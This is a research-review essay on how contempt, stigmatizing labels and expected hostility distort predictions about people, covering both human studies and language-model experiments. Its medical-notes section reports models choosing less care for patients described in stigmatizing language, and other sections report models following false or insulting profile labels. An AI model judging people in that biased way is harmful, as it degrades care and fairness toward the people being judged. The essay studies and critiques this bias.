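Larger studies have tested how well people predict the opinions of those they disagree with. In 2024, Bryony Payne, Geoffrey Bird and Caroline Catmur recruited 256 Americans, half left-leaning and half right-leaning. According to King's College London's *People are consistently and confidently wrong about those with opposing views* (2024), each participant gave an opinion on a statement, such as one about whether immigrants benefit society, and then saw a real person's answer. The researchers counted that person as in-group if the two agreed and out-group if they didn't. The participant then predicted the same person's answer to a second statement, for instance on abortion.

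Participants' predictions were right just over half the time for the in-group and 39% of the time for the out-group, according to Nautilus' *We're Bad at Understanding Our Political Opponents* (2024). Their confidence was nearly the same, at 74% for the in-group and 72% for the out-group. They could see up to five more of a person's answers before settling on a prediction. Correct predictions earned more money, but each extra answer reduced the payment. Participants predicted the out-group less accurately even though they asked for at least as much information about it as about the in-group.

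This result makes laziness an unlikely explanation. Someone who saw opponents as mindless would have had little reason to pay for more of their opinions. The payment may have overcome a habit of ignoring opponents' minds, but then that habit can't explain the remaining errors.

*Feedback on Mental State Inferences Improves Accuracy and Awareness* (Payne, Bird and Catmur, 2025) found a smaller gap. In the first experiment, 142 participants were right 44.5% of the time about the in-group and 38.3% about the out-group. Only exact answers on a five-point scale counted as correct, so random guessing would have scored 20%. Average confidence was again similar, at 73 out of 100 for the in-group and 71 for the out-group.

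Confidence was a poorer guide to accuracy when participants made predictions about the out-group. The correlation between a participant's confidence and accuracy averaged about 0.3 for the in-group and 0.16 for the out-group. In 2024, Payne had told King's College London that the more confident people are about understanding those with different views, the more likely they are to be wrong. The later out-group figure doesn't support that, because confident predictions about the out-group were still slightly more likely to be right.

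The difference in accuracy could come from people assuming that others think as they do. Suppose a participant supports legal abortion and equal treatment in hiring, two opinions that often go together. The participant's own view on hiring is then a good guess at the view of a target who also supports legal abortion, but is more likely to be wrong for a target who opposes it. A participant who made this assumption about everyone would predict the in-group more accurately, even without thinking any less of the out-group.

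The choice of targets in the 2025 study may have made this worse. To avoid unusual cases, Payne and colleagues picked people who had given the most common answers to the statements. Participants who disagreed with a target were therefore often in the minority, so their own opinions were a poor guide to the target's. They would have predicted well by guessing the most common answers.

### What feedback improved

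The 2025 study was mainly about whether people can learn from their mistakes. In the first experiment, half the participants saw the true answers for eight predictions they had gotten wrong, four about the in-group and four about the out-group. They could then revise 16 of their other predictions. The feedback made them less confident but no more accurate than participants who had received none. Eight corrections may be too few to learn from, and people who share one opinion can differ on many others.

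In the second experiment, 90 new participants learned whether each of their 40 predictions was right or wrong, but not the correct answers. They could then revise their predictions. Accuracy rose in both groups, with no sign that one improved more than the other.

Some improvement was guaranteed, because participants could keep their correct answers and rule out the wrong ones. Someone who started with 45% correct and guessed at random among the four remaining options would reach 59%:

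> 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.25 ≈ 0.59

Participants did better than this kind of baseline for both the in-group and the out-group, so they had some idea of what the other person thought. Their advantage may be overstated, because Payne and colleagues excluded the 13% of trials in which someone kept an answer after learning it was wrong.

Feedback also removed the difference in how well confidence tracked accuracy. But participants were answering the same question a second time, so the experiment doesn't show whether correcting one mistake about a person helps with the next prediction about them. In the 2024 study, seeing more of a person's real answers did not close the gap. Both results suggest that it is easier to make people less confident than to teach them what someone else thinks.

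### News articles about invented immigrants

Unlike these studies, the three experiments in *Anti‐social learning* (Payne, Bird and Catmur, 2025) changed the words that introduced the target, which makes them the closest human parallel to rewriting a prompt. The experiments used real newspaper articles about immigrants but replaced the immigrants with fictional aliens called Cloods or Zyns, so that readers would have no existing opinions about them.

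The experiments measured individuation by how much readers used their beliefs about a particular alien to predict its thoughts. In one story, an alien called Cloodley leaves some keys on a kitchen counter, and a janitor moves them to a lost-and-found box. Readers said where Cloodley would expect to find the keys. A trusting character should expect them on the counter, while a paranoid one might suspect somebody had moved them.

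Payne and colleagues inferred how paranoid each reader thought Cloodley was from two sets of ratings. Readers rated Cloodley on six traits, such as caution and trust, and later rated how strongly each trait goes with paranoia. If a reader rated Cloodley's caution at 80 out of 100 and the link between caution and paranoia at 50 out of 100, caution would add 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to Cloodley's paranoia score. Traits the reader thought paranoid people lack, such as trust, would lower the score. The more closely a reader's answers about the keys and similar objects followed these scores, the more the reader was individuating.

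In the first experiment, 128 British participants read articles from the left-leaning *Guardian* and the right-leaning *Daily Mail*, without knowing the source. The *Guardian* articles made readers feel more empathy for the aliens and see them as warmer and more competent. These effects are very unlikely to be due to chance. Readers also individuated more after the *Guardian* articles, but this difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The articles covered different events, so the language may not have caused these differences.

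To isolate the effect of language, Payne and colleagues used only *Guardian* articles in the second experiment and removed the words for thoughts and feelings, the first-person language, both or neither. None of these changes had a significant effect on individuation among 256 new participants, but keeping the words for thoughts and feelings made the aliens seem somewhat more trusting and carefree.

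In the third experiment, Payne and colleagues gave 200 participants articles with 0, 12 or 24 mental-state terms. The overall effect on individuation was again not significant (p = 0.334), but a follow-up comparison found more individuation with 24 terms than with none (p = 0.015). They conclude that a text needs many of these terms to have an effect, which would explain the second experiment's null result, since its articles had about 16 on average. They could be right, but chance could also produce one borderline result in three main tests. There is little sign that individuation rises steadily with the number of terms, and nobody has shown where a threshold would lie.

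The experiments also can't show whether anyone became more or less accurate, because Cloodley doesn't exist and there is no right answer about what Cloodley thinks. Individuation can also go too far, as it did when simulated survey respondents relied too heavily on their profiles. In *Novel theory of mind task demonstrates representation of minds*, Long, Cuve and colleagues (2022) did find that people who judged a target's traits more accurately also tended to infer the target's mental states more accurately. But the strength and even the direction of the relationship depended on which trait and which mental state were involved. Using a person's traits to predict their thoughts should therefore help only if the traits are judged correctly and are relevant to those thoughts.

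Removing words about someone's thoughts is also a milder change than calling them vermin. The articles described migration in ordinary newspaper language, and a slur might have a stronger or different effect.

### Whether dislike or unfamiliarity explains the errors

Political disagreement is a poor proxy for dehumanization, because you can think your neighbor is wrong about taxes without doubting that she has a rich inner life. You may also predict her badly because you know fewer people who think as she does. Research suggests that familiarity improves accuracy. *The influence of in-groups and out-groups on the theory-of-mind processing* describes a study by Gönültaş and colleagues of Turkish children, aged about 12 on average. The children reasoned equally well in general about Turks, Syrians living in Turkey and Northern Europeans, but inferred the mental states of Turks more accurately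 than those of either other group. The article also describes research by Elfenbein and Ambady in which people who had more contact with a group recognized its emotions faster and more accurately.

Dislike is a second possible explanation. Florence Enock, Harriet Over and colleagues argue that many apparent signs of dehumanization are really signs of thinking a group is unkind. Bunce and colleagues found an overlap between "uniquely human" and kind emotions in infrahumanization research. This overlap was even more common in the ten most-cited papers, where it affected 95.5% of studies.

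Enock and colleagues (2021), in *Intergroup preference, not dehumanization, explains social biases in emotion attribution*, separated humanness from kindness by adding unpleasant emotions that people also consider uniquely human, such as arrogance and contempt. They tested seven kinds of group, including political and religious ones. Participants attributed fewer kind emotions and more unkind ones to out-groups, whether or not the emotions were uniquely human. Enock and Over later found no connection between attributing uniquely human emotions to people and helping them, once they controlled for how kind the emotions were. *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions* reports a similar result for character traits and punishment.

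Jeroen Vaes defends the dehumanization account, arguing that far more studies have found dehumanization beyond ordinary prejudice than Enock and colleagues acknowledge. The brain scans by Bruneau and colleagues, which separated dehumanization from dislike, also fit the idea that people can be seen as animals, because the left frontal area responded strongly when participants judged animals or low-status human groups and less when they judged high-status groups. Simon and Gutsell report that their results held after they controlled for how positively participants viewed their partners.

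The critique is strongest against the emotion-based research it targets. It doesn't show that blatantly comparing people to animals expresses only dislike. But the replies mostly show that dehumanization is a different attitude from dislike, and it could still affect the accuracy of predictions in the same way.

Dislike and dehumanization may lead to different mistakes in prediction. A manager who dislikes the tenant who is behind on rent would expect arrogance and contempt from her, and might predict that she will ignore the offer out of spite. A manager who sees her as less than human would expect neither spite nor embarrassment, and might predict that she will do whatever is easiest. Only counting the complex emotions the manager attributes to her could miss this difference, since spite is complex too.

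### When misunderstanding comes first

The usual explanation for these errors is that people who dehumanize someone stop thinking about that person's mind. In *Imagined otherness fuels blatant dehumanization of outgroups*, van Loon, Goldberg and Srivastava (2024) argue that thinking about other people's minds can also cause dehumanization if those minds seem strange enough.

Van Loon and colleagues study the ideas that people associate with a concept. One American might connect freedom with low government regulation, for example, and another with civil liberties. The researchers asked Republicans and Democrats what members of the other party would associate with America and what a typical human would associate with it, then measured the gap between the two sets of answers. In a study of 771 people, those who saw a larger gap also dehumanized the other party more, even after accounting for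 how different the party seemed in general and how strongly people identified with their own side.

To test whether seeing people as different leads to dehumanizing them, rather than the reverse, van Loon and colleagues ran a second study with 398 participants. They varied how different the other party appeared from the typical respondent, and found that making it seem more different increased dehumanization. They expect this effect only for concepts that matter to a group's identity, and expect it to be weaker among people who don't care what most others think, such as members of a cult.

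Neither study checked whether participants were right about the other party. But the results suggest how inaccuracy and dehumanization could be correlated even if dehumanizing people doesn't make predictions about them less accurate. Someone who overestimates how extreme or hostile the other party is may dehumanize its members as a result. People who dehumanize more would then make worse predictions, even though the misunderstanding came first. Misunderstanding and dehumanization could also reinforce each other.

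The findings also suggest that paying more attention to a person's mind may not lead to better predictions. Someone who believes that opponents think in alien ways may reason about them at length and still be wrong, though rivalry can sometimes make people more attentive. In their feedback study, Payne and colleagues cite a comprehensive series of tests by Eyal, Steffel and Epley and conclude that imagining another person's perspective may not improve accuracy either, especially when that person's thoughts differ from one's own. Eyal and colleagues recommend getting the other person's perspective instead, which for the tenant would mean asking her.

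## How degrading or group-based descriptions of a person change a model's predictions

Most research on human judges can only observe the attitudes they already hold. With a language model, a researcher can describe the same tenant twice, changing only the noun used for the tenant, and compare the two predictions. One experiment came close to this by rewriting medical notes, but the patients were invented, so there were no real outcomes to check the model's answers against. Survey studies can compare predictions with real answers, but they vary demographic details and political statements rather than insults.

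### One tenant under two nouns

A language model predicts text from the text that comes before it, so every word in a prompt makes some continuations more likely. The word "tenant" appears in leases, repair requests and court records, which cover many kinds of behavior, while "freeloader" probably appears mostly in complaints about people who dodge calls and make excuses. If a prompt describes a tenant as a freeloader, the model may therefore predict that she won't answer a message, even if the prompt also mentions that she answered her last two within a day.

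Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the change that the word should make. It works with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Tenants who answered earlier messages promptly reply to the offer 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. Calling one of them a freeloader should multiply those odds by this ratio:

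> share of repliers the manager calls freeloaders ÷ share of non-repliers the manager calls freeloaders

Suppose a tenant's record suggests an 80% chance of a reply, which is odds of 4 to 1, and the manager calls the tenant a freeloader. If, among tenants with the same record, the manager uses that word for 10% of those who go on to reply and 30% of those who don't, the ratio is one third. The odds fall to 4 to 3, so the forecast should drop to 57%. If the manager calls everyone in arrears a freeloader, the ratio is 1 and the forecast should stay at 80%.

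The contemptuous label may carry true information, so a lower forecast in response to it is not necessarily an error. But the model usually has only one of the manager's prompts, so it has to guess what the word means from how people in general use it.

The label could also displace the facts. These invented forecasts show the difference:

| Tenant's record | "Tenant" | "Freeloader" added to the record | "Freeloader" in place of the record |
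|---|---|---|---|
| Answered earlier messages promptly | 80% | 57% | 35% |
| Didn't answer them | 40% | 18% | 35% |

If the model replaces the record with the label instead of adding the label to it, the manager can no longer see whom to call.

### Stigmatizing words in medical notes

In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote neutral notes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia, then changed each note in up to 21 ways. Seven changes cast doubt on the patient's honesty, seven blamed the patient, and seven used demeaning language. For example, "still has 10/10 pain" became "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10.'" Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then chose one of four treatment options. The option with the least care scored 0, the one with the most scored 100, and the two in between scored 50.

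All nine models tended to choose less care after reading the stigmatizing notes, although some barely changed their choices for particular conditions. A single stigmatizing sentence shifted the choices, and more sentences shifted them further. Expressions of doubt had the largest effect on treatment. The wording mattered far more than the patient's name, age, gender or race.

The effect on treatment was largest for fibromyalgia, which has no objective biomarker. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because the models had fewer firm facts to rely on. If so, a contemptuous label should harm predictions most when the prompt contains little else about the person.

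The models also filled in a ten-item scale of clinicians' attitudes. Four items are predictions of how likely the patient is to exaggerate discomfort, ignore medical advice, abuse drugs or manipulate staff. Total scores became less favorable for every model and every condition, and blame had the largest effect. The totals also include items on liking and respect, so they don't measure the predictions alone.

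None of this shows a loss of accuracy. The patients are fictional, so there is no right answer about whether they exaggerate, just as there was none about what the alien Cloodley thinks. The treatment scores don't measure accuracy either, because a score of 100 means the most care, which isn't always the best care.

The notes also differ in the facts they include. Huang and colleagues kept vital signs and laboratory results the same, and they attribute any change in the models' answers to the wording alone. But in the neutral sickle cell note, the patient missed an appointment because his new apartment made the journey difficult. In the stigmatizing version, he "no-showed" and has been "cussing at" a nurse. A reader of the second note would reasonably expect more missed appointments and more conflict, so the different facts may justify some of the change in the models' answers.

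Huang and colleagues let the model most affected in each condition reason at length, which reduced the effect on treatment but didn't remove it. Their main results come from models with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum, so they may overstate the effect on a model that reasons before answering.

The other remedy, having the model first rewrite the note in neutral language, helped less. Huang and colleagues conclude that models have trouble recognizing stigmatizing language. Another explanation is that the rewriting instructions forbade adding information, so the model couldn't restore an excuse the stigmatizing note had left out.

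### A stranger's profile

A survey experiment can show whether a label makes predictions less accurate. In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) had models predict people's survey answers, each from eight of the person's other answers. The data came from 1,000 members of a Pew Research Center panel, who answered 63 questions about economic inequality, and 1,513 Americans, who answered 27 questions about national identity. Some prompts added 15 demographic facts about the person, such as age, income and religion. Others presented a randomly chosen stranger's facts as the person's own.

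Giving a model a stranger's profile made its individual predictions worse. For GPT-6.1 Terra, a person's own profile improved the Brier score by 0.045 compared with no profile, while a stranger's worsened it by 0.036. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse with a stranger's profile than with none. A shorter, ten-fact profile of a stranger worsened the predictions of eight of eleven open models.

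The models' predictions strongly followed the income label. In the Pew panel, people with household incomes of $100,000 or more were 45 percentage points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to own stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside retirement accounts. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the profiles, the median open model predicted a gap of 51 points between people labeled with these income levels, but only 2 points between people who actually had them.

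A model can reasonably follow a false profile, since the prompt presents it as true. A simple statistical model fitted to human answers also followed the false labels, but it made more use of each person's own answers. Wang and colleagues tested this on 1,281 differences between groups in the Pew panel, each of at least 5 points. With shuffled profiles, the statistical model still reproduced 27% of these differences between people's real groups, while the median language model reproduced 12%.

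A model might give "freeloader" less weight than a demographic profile, because the insult is mostly an opinion and the profile makes factual claims. But eight true answers did not stop a misleading description from distorting these predictions, and a tenant's two quick replies may not stop an insult from doing the same.

Labels sometimes have little effect on a model's predictions. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports that replacing a person's entire demographic identity changed a model's answers by less than 2% of their error, and the changes didn't reliably move toward the new group's real opinions. Anyone who tests a slur and finds no effect should therefore check whether the model responds to accurate descriptions on the same questions.

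### Groups that look too alike or too different

Even a correct label helps only if the model has learned how the group differs from others. When the prompt included each person's own profile, the eleven open models that Wang and colleagues tested usually understated the differences between groups, with the median model showing about a fifth of the real difference. In the Pew panel, the share who thought the federal government shouldn't prioritize reducing economic inequality was 20 percentage points lower among Black people than among White people, but seven of the eleven models put the two groups within 5 points of each other.

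Sometimes the models were wrong about which group was more likely to hold a view. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government isn't responsible for providing adequate retirement income. Seven models predicted that atheists would be more likely to say so.

The median model reproduced 76% of the differences in people's circumstances, such as debts and savings, but 22% of the differences in their opinions. This comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that a group label is a poorer guide to people's opinions than to their circumstances. Newer and larger models did better but still fell short of the statistical model. GPT-6.1 Terra reproduced 59% of all the Pew differences and Gemma 4 31B reproduced 60%, compared with 82% for the statistical model.

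Other studies found the opposite problem. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that, with nearly every model and prompt style, simulated people's opinions were more closely tied to their demographics than real people's are. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between groups and give some answers almost unanimously. These results are consistent with the earlier finding that simulated Europeans' answers depended too much on their profiles.

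Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers collect the answers. If a model gives each atheist a 60% chance of agreeing with a statement and each Catholic a 40% chance, recording only the most likely answer would make every atheist agree and every Catholic disagree, a gap of 100 points. Wang and colleagues averaged the probabilities instead, which would give a gap of 20 points in this example. They suggest that collecting one answer per respondent, as Pew did, may enlarge small differences.

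"Flattening" can also mean making the members of one group look too much like each other. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) cites earlier research in which models reduced varied groups to uniform stereotypes, and argues that training a raw model to be an assistant makes its answers less varied. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that models playing Middle Eastern and Hispanic people described themselves in less varied terms than models playing people of other ethnic groups. This comparison shows that the models' output changed, but not whether it became less accurate, because it doesn't measure how varied real people's descriptions would be.

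A label can lead a model to exaggerate the differences between groups and overlook the differences within them. For example, if the label "freeloader" makes a model predict that a tenant will stay silent, the model may overstate how much freeloaders differ from other tenants and miss that some of them would speak up.

Models can also predict some groups less accurately than others. Smith (2026) reports in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that digital twins, simulated copies of individual respondents, were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. Pew could measure these errors by comparing the twins with real panelists, but the comparison doesn't show that contemptuous associations caused them.

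### When an accurate description exaggerates

A strongly worded description can distort a prediction even when it is true. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, built personas from people who took part in the 2020 American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. Each persona listed the person's demographics, ideology and main political concerns, along with three kinds of partisan statement:

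- lists of what the person loves and hates, such as "You hate Donald Trump"
- party identification, such as "You are a strong Democrat"
- the person's vote in 2020

The love and hate lists came from the survey's feeling thermometer, on which people rate parties, politicians and groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Anything rated 10 or lower went on the hate list, and anything rated 90 or higher went on the love list. Michailidis and colleagues then asked the model, answering as each person, to rate both parties, and calculated a gap:

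> thermometer gap = rating of own party − rating of the other party

With the full persona, the average gap was 15 points larger than in the survey. Removing only the love and hate lists brought the gap back to the survey value. Also removing party identification and the vote made it smaller than in the survey. These figures come from GPT-4o mini, an old model, but Michailidis and colleagues report consistent results with GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Mistral Small 3.2.

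The lists were based on the person's own ratings, so false information can't explain the exaggeration. The wording may have led the model to extend a feeling about one target to related ones. Someone who rated Trump at 5 and the Republican Party at 30 would get the statement "You hate Donald Trump," and the model might then rate the whole party near zero. Michailidis and colleagues suggest that salience explains the exaggeration. A survey records people's positions on an issue but not how much they care about it, while a model treats every statement in its persona as an instruction to act on.

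With the lists removed, models answering as partisans still attributed almost every bad trait to the other side. This changed only when party identification was removed too. The survey had no comparable trait questions, so nobody knows how far those answers were from the truth.

The same was true of whom the simulated people would follow on social media. With all three kinds of statement removed, 46.0% of simulated Democrats and 22.4% of simulated Republicans said they would follow someone from the other party. In a study of Twitter during the 2012 election, 33% of liberals and 20% of conservatives followed people on the other side, though it sampled only users who followed politicians. The persona that best predicted feelings about the parties was therefore not the best at predicting behavior.

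Matching the average gap also doesn't show that the model predicted individuals correctly. The lists contained real information about who felt most strongly, so removing them could have made the average more accurate while making it harder to tell mild partisans from strong ones. The published comparison can't show whether this happened because it uses party averages.

Adding harmless details to a description may not weaken the effect of a strong statement. When Michailidis and colleagues added "You love soccer" or "You hate soccer" to each persona in a simulated social network, political polarization didn't change. Similarly, if a manager calls a tenant a freeloader, mentioning that the tenant gardens may not offset the word's effect on a model's predictions.

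### Which details improve a prediction

*When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing five facts about each respondent in four German and American survey datasets. Six open models from the Qwen and Llama families used those facts to predict answers to 20 questions per survey. Respondents were sharply divided on half of the questions and nearly unanimous on the rest.

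Fröhling and colleagues measured disagreement on questions with unordered answers using normalized entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when people split evenly among the options. A yes-or-no question with a 95–5 split scores about 0.29.

Personas brought the predicted distribution of answers closer to the real one, and they worked best on divisive questions. Without a persona, the models did better when nearly everyone agreed. That makes sense because a model's default answer is often the majority view, which is already close to correct when the majority is overwhelming. Whether a tenant replies to an offer is a divisive question, with 60% replying and 40% not, so relevant facts about her should be useful.

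The best facts were those most strongly correlated with the answer in existing survey data. Models that chose the facts themselves did worse, and their choices were unstable. Even the most consistent one, Llama 3.3 70B, picked the same fact for a question in only 58% of runs on average. Models are thus unreliable at judging which facts about a person matter, so they could easily give too much weight to a vivid but uninformative insult.

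Fröhling and colleagues cite research by Luz de Araujo and colleagues in which adding irrelevant details to a persona, such as a name or favorite color, lowered performance by up to 30 percentage points. Those tasks had objectively correct answers and weren't about predicting people, but the finding suggests that a word can lower performance without being hostile. A researcher would therefore also have to test an equally irrelevant but neutral word before attributing a worse forecast to contempt.

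Fröhling and colleagues scored only the overall distribution of answers, so a model could do well on their measure while getting many individuals wrong.

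## How the expectation of hostility shifts judgments about people

A manager can make a model suspicious of a tenant without labeling her, by warning that tenants who are behind on rent lie. The warning may make the model quicker to accuse people, which helps in some buildings and hurts in others. It may also change how well the model distinguishes tenants who are avoiding the manager from those who aren't.

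### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, measures these two effects separately. Suppose a judge must decide whether each tenant is evasive, meaning deliberately avoiding the manager. Evasive tenants give more evidence of this on average, such as slow replies or a changing story, but the groups overlap because honest tenants also reply late and misremember things. The judge sets a threshold and calls a tenant evasive if the evidence exceeds it.

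Two rates describe the judge's answers. The hit rate, H, is the share of evasive tenants whom the judge calls evasive. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of the other tenants whom the judge wrongly calls evasive. Sensitivity (d′) and the threshold (c) follow from them:

> d′ = z(H) − z(F)
>
> c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two groups' average evidence, and it is 0 for a judge who is guessing. The threshold, c, is 0 when it lies halfway between the groups. It is positive when the judge is reluctant to call anyone evasive and negative when the judge does so readily. Both formulas assume that the evidence in the two groups follows bell curves of equal width.

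Here are a neutral judge and a suspicious one, with invented rates:

| | Neutral judge | Suspicious judge |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, H | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| False-alarm rate, F | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.12 | 2.11 |
| Threshold, c | 0.22 | −0.59 |
| Accuracy when 10% of tenants are evasive | 89% | 71% |
| Accuracy when 80% of tenants are evasive | 82% | 90% |

The judges are equally good at telling evasive tenants from the others, but the suspicious one needs less evidence to make an accusation. In a building with 100 tenants, 10 of them evasive, the neutral judge catches 8 and wrongly accuses 9 others. The suspicious judge catches 9 or 10 but wrongly accuses 29, so only a quarter of that judge's accusations are correct. If 80 of the tenants are evasive, the suspicious judge catches 12 more than the neutral judge and wrongly accuses only about 4 more. The two judges are equally accurate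 when about 59% of tenants are evasive.

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the threshold that gives the highest accuracy is:

> best c = ln(share not evasive ÷ share evasive) ÷ d′

The ideal threshold for the building where 80% of tenants are evasive is −0.65, close to the suspicious judge's threshold. For the building where 10% are evasive, it is 1.04, so even the neutral judge accuses people too readily there. A judge using that ideal threshold would miss about half of the evasive tenants but still be right 93% of the time. A neutral tone in a prompt therefore doesn't guarantee that the model's threshold suits the people it is judging.

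Accuracy alone can hide a loss of sensitivity. Suppose a warning makes a model more likely to call people evasive but also worse at telling who is, so that its hit rate is 0.90 and its false-alarm rate is 0.42. Its sensitivity is only 1.5, but in the building where 80% are evasive it would be right 84% of the time, more often than the neutral judge. In the other building, a judge who never calls anyone evasive would be right 90% of the time, which is also more often than the neutral judge.

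### Detectives and hired experts

Police investigators often judge people with suspicion. Meissner and Kassin (2002), in *He's guilty!*, used signal detection theory to examine how training and experience affect judgments of whether others are lying. Neither made people better at telling lies from truths, but both seemed to make them readier to answer "deceit." Meissner and Kassin found this pattern in earlier research and in a new lie-detection test they gave to North American investigators. The job may not have caused all of the difference, because suspicious people may be more likely to become investigators.

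Suspicion can also make people believe things too easily. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005), in *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One*, asked students and police investigators to judge confessions by ten prison inmates, half of them true and half invented for the study. The investigators were more confident and more likely to judge the inmates guilty, but the students were generally more accurate. An investigator who expects guilt tends to accept a false confession. Similarly, a model biased against tenants might predict that a tenant who says she has been ill is lying and that one who says she spent the rent on a holiday is telling the truth.

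In a second experiment, Kassin and colleagues told participants that half of the confessions were false. This removed the investigators' bias toward guilt but did not make them more accurate. Similarly, telling a model how many tenants are evasive might correct how often it accuses tenants without helping it choose whom to accuse.

Who someone works for can also make them judge people more harshly. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files and score each offender on two standard risk assessments. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, the experts had agreed to do paid consulting in exchange for a two-day workshop on such tests. The researchers misled some into thinking they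 were working for the prosecution and others for the defense.

Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution rated the offenders as more dangerous. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, the effect was dramatic, and it was much larger on the more subjective of the two assessments. Both sides rated the same real files, so facts about the offenders can't explain the difference. The scores can't all have been right, but the experiment didn't compare them with what the offenders later did, so it doesn't show which side was closer.

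This is a human parallel to giving a model an antagonistic role. Nobody insulted the offenders or told the experts to be harsh. A prompt that says "You are advising the landlord" could similarly shift a model's predictions even if it contains no hostile language. The difference between the two assessments also fits the finding that stigmatizing medical notes affected treatment most where there was no objective biomarker. Suspicion should therefore distort a judgment of a tenant's sincerity more than a count of her late payments.

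### What partisans think of each other

Unlike the forensic experiment, research on politics has a true answer to compare with people's expectations. A meta-perception is a belief about what another group thinks of one's own, and researchers can check it by asking the other group.

In *Exaggerated meta-perceptions predict intergroup hostility between American political partisans*, Moore-Berg, Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues (2020) studied a representative sample of 1,056 Americans and a second sample of 2,707 people followed over time. Democrats and Republicans disliked and dehumanized each other about equally. Each side thought the other's dislike and dehumanization were about twice as strong as they were. The error was largest among strong liberals and strong conservatives. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Democrats and Republicans Dislike Each Other Far Less Than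 Most Believe*, though, at least 70% of people in each party overestimated the other side's hostility.

Estimates of support for violence are further off. *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans’ support for partisan violence* (Mernyk, Pink and colleagues, 2022) found in four studies that people estimated the other party's support for violence, or willingness to engage in it, at 3.5 to 5.4 times the true level. The gap was even wider in *Democrats overestimate Republicans’ support for political violence more than vice versa*. Democrats estimated that 29.6% of Republicans would report supporting political violence, when 1.8% did, and Republicans estimated 19.5% for Democrats, when 3.5% did.

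Measured support for political violence depends on how the question is asked. More in Common's *From Our Archives*, published in 2026, includes a survey from July 2024, just after the assassination attempt on Donald Trump, in which 13% of Republicans agreed that violence against Democrats was now justified. Democrats guessed 47%. More in Common notes that vague questions and careless answers can inflate reported support. But even 13% is far below the guess, so the choice of question doesn't explain the whole error.

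Part of the error may have little to do with hostility. When the true figure is 2%, guesses can hardly be too low, so careless guessing alone will produce an overestimate. Mernyk and colleagues also didn't pay participants for accuracy, and earlier research found that such payments make people's beliefs about the other party more accurate. Some of these estimates may be quick expressions of anger that people would revise if they were paid to be accurate.

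An overestimate this large would still make a forecast much worse. If a forecaster gave every Republican in the survey a 29.6% chance of reporting support for violence, the Brier score would be about 0.095, compared with 0.018 for a forecaster who gave everyone the correct 1.8%. Yet if they had to answer yes or no, both forecasters would answer "no" for everyone and be right 98% of the time. A hostile expectation could similarly make a model's probabilities less accurate without changing any of its yes-or-no predictions.

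People don't always overestimate hostility. *Why partisans feel hated* (Lees, Cikara and Druckman, 2024) used surveys of the same Americans before and after the 2020 election. Participants rated the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) and guessed how its typical member would rate theirs. Before the election, the guesses were accurate on average, although individuals varied widely. Afterward, two-thirds of the guesses were too negative, with a median error of about 7 points.

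The change came mostly from the people being judged, whose actual dislike fell by about 3 points after the election, while the dislike people expected rose by about 1 point. An expectation can therefore become too hostile simply because people don't update it. A model has the same problem if it learned about a group during a bitter period and has to predict its members' behavior in a calmer one.

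These results are hard to reconcile with the finding that partisans think the other side's dislike is twice as strong as it is. The scale may partly explain the conflict. The average rating before the election was already below 19 out of 100, so people could overestimate the other side's dislike by at most 19 points but could underestimate it by 81.

Competition itself seems to distort how people think other groups see them. In *Inaccurate group meta-perceptions drive negative out-group attributions in competitive contexts*, Lees and Cikara ran seven experiments and a survey with 4,282 people in total. They found that people overestimated how negatively the other group would view their own group's actions when the groups were competing, but not when they were cooperating. This is one of the better reasons to expect that a prompt that describes tenants as opponents would make a model's predictions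 about them too negative.

The partisan studies mostly compare averages, so they measure bias but not sensitivity. A Democrat who thinks 30% of Republicans support violence might still be good at telling which of two Republicans is more likely to support it. Testing that would require predictions about particular people. Payne and colleagues collected such predictions in their experiments, but the predictions were about people's opinions, so they don't show how well anyone can identify a hostile opponent.

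### Replacing the expectation with facts

If people make bad predictions because they expect too much hostility, telling them how hostile others actually are should improve their predictions. Most researchers who have tried this wanted to reduce hostility rather than improve accuracy, so they mainly measured people's attitudes afterward.

Mernyk and colleagues showed some participants the other party's true answers next to their own guesses. These participants then expressed less support for violence, or less willingness to engage in it, than a comparison group. The effect was largest for those whose guesses had been furthest off, and a follow-up still detected an effect a month later. Seeing the true answers did not reduce participants' dislike of the other party. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a similar experiment in which partisans who learned how much the other side actually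 dehumanized them then dehumanized that side less. *Intergroup Meta-Respect Perceptions in a Context of Conflict* (2025) cites research from outside the United States in which Jewish and Arab citizens each underestimated how strongly the other group opposed violence, and became more opposed to it themselves after learning the truth.

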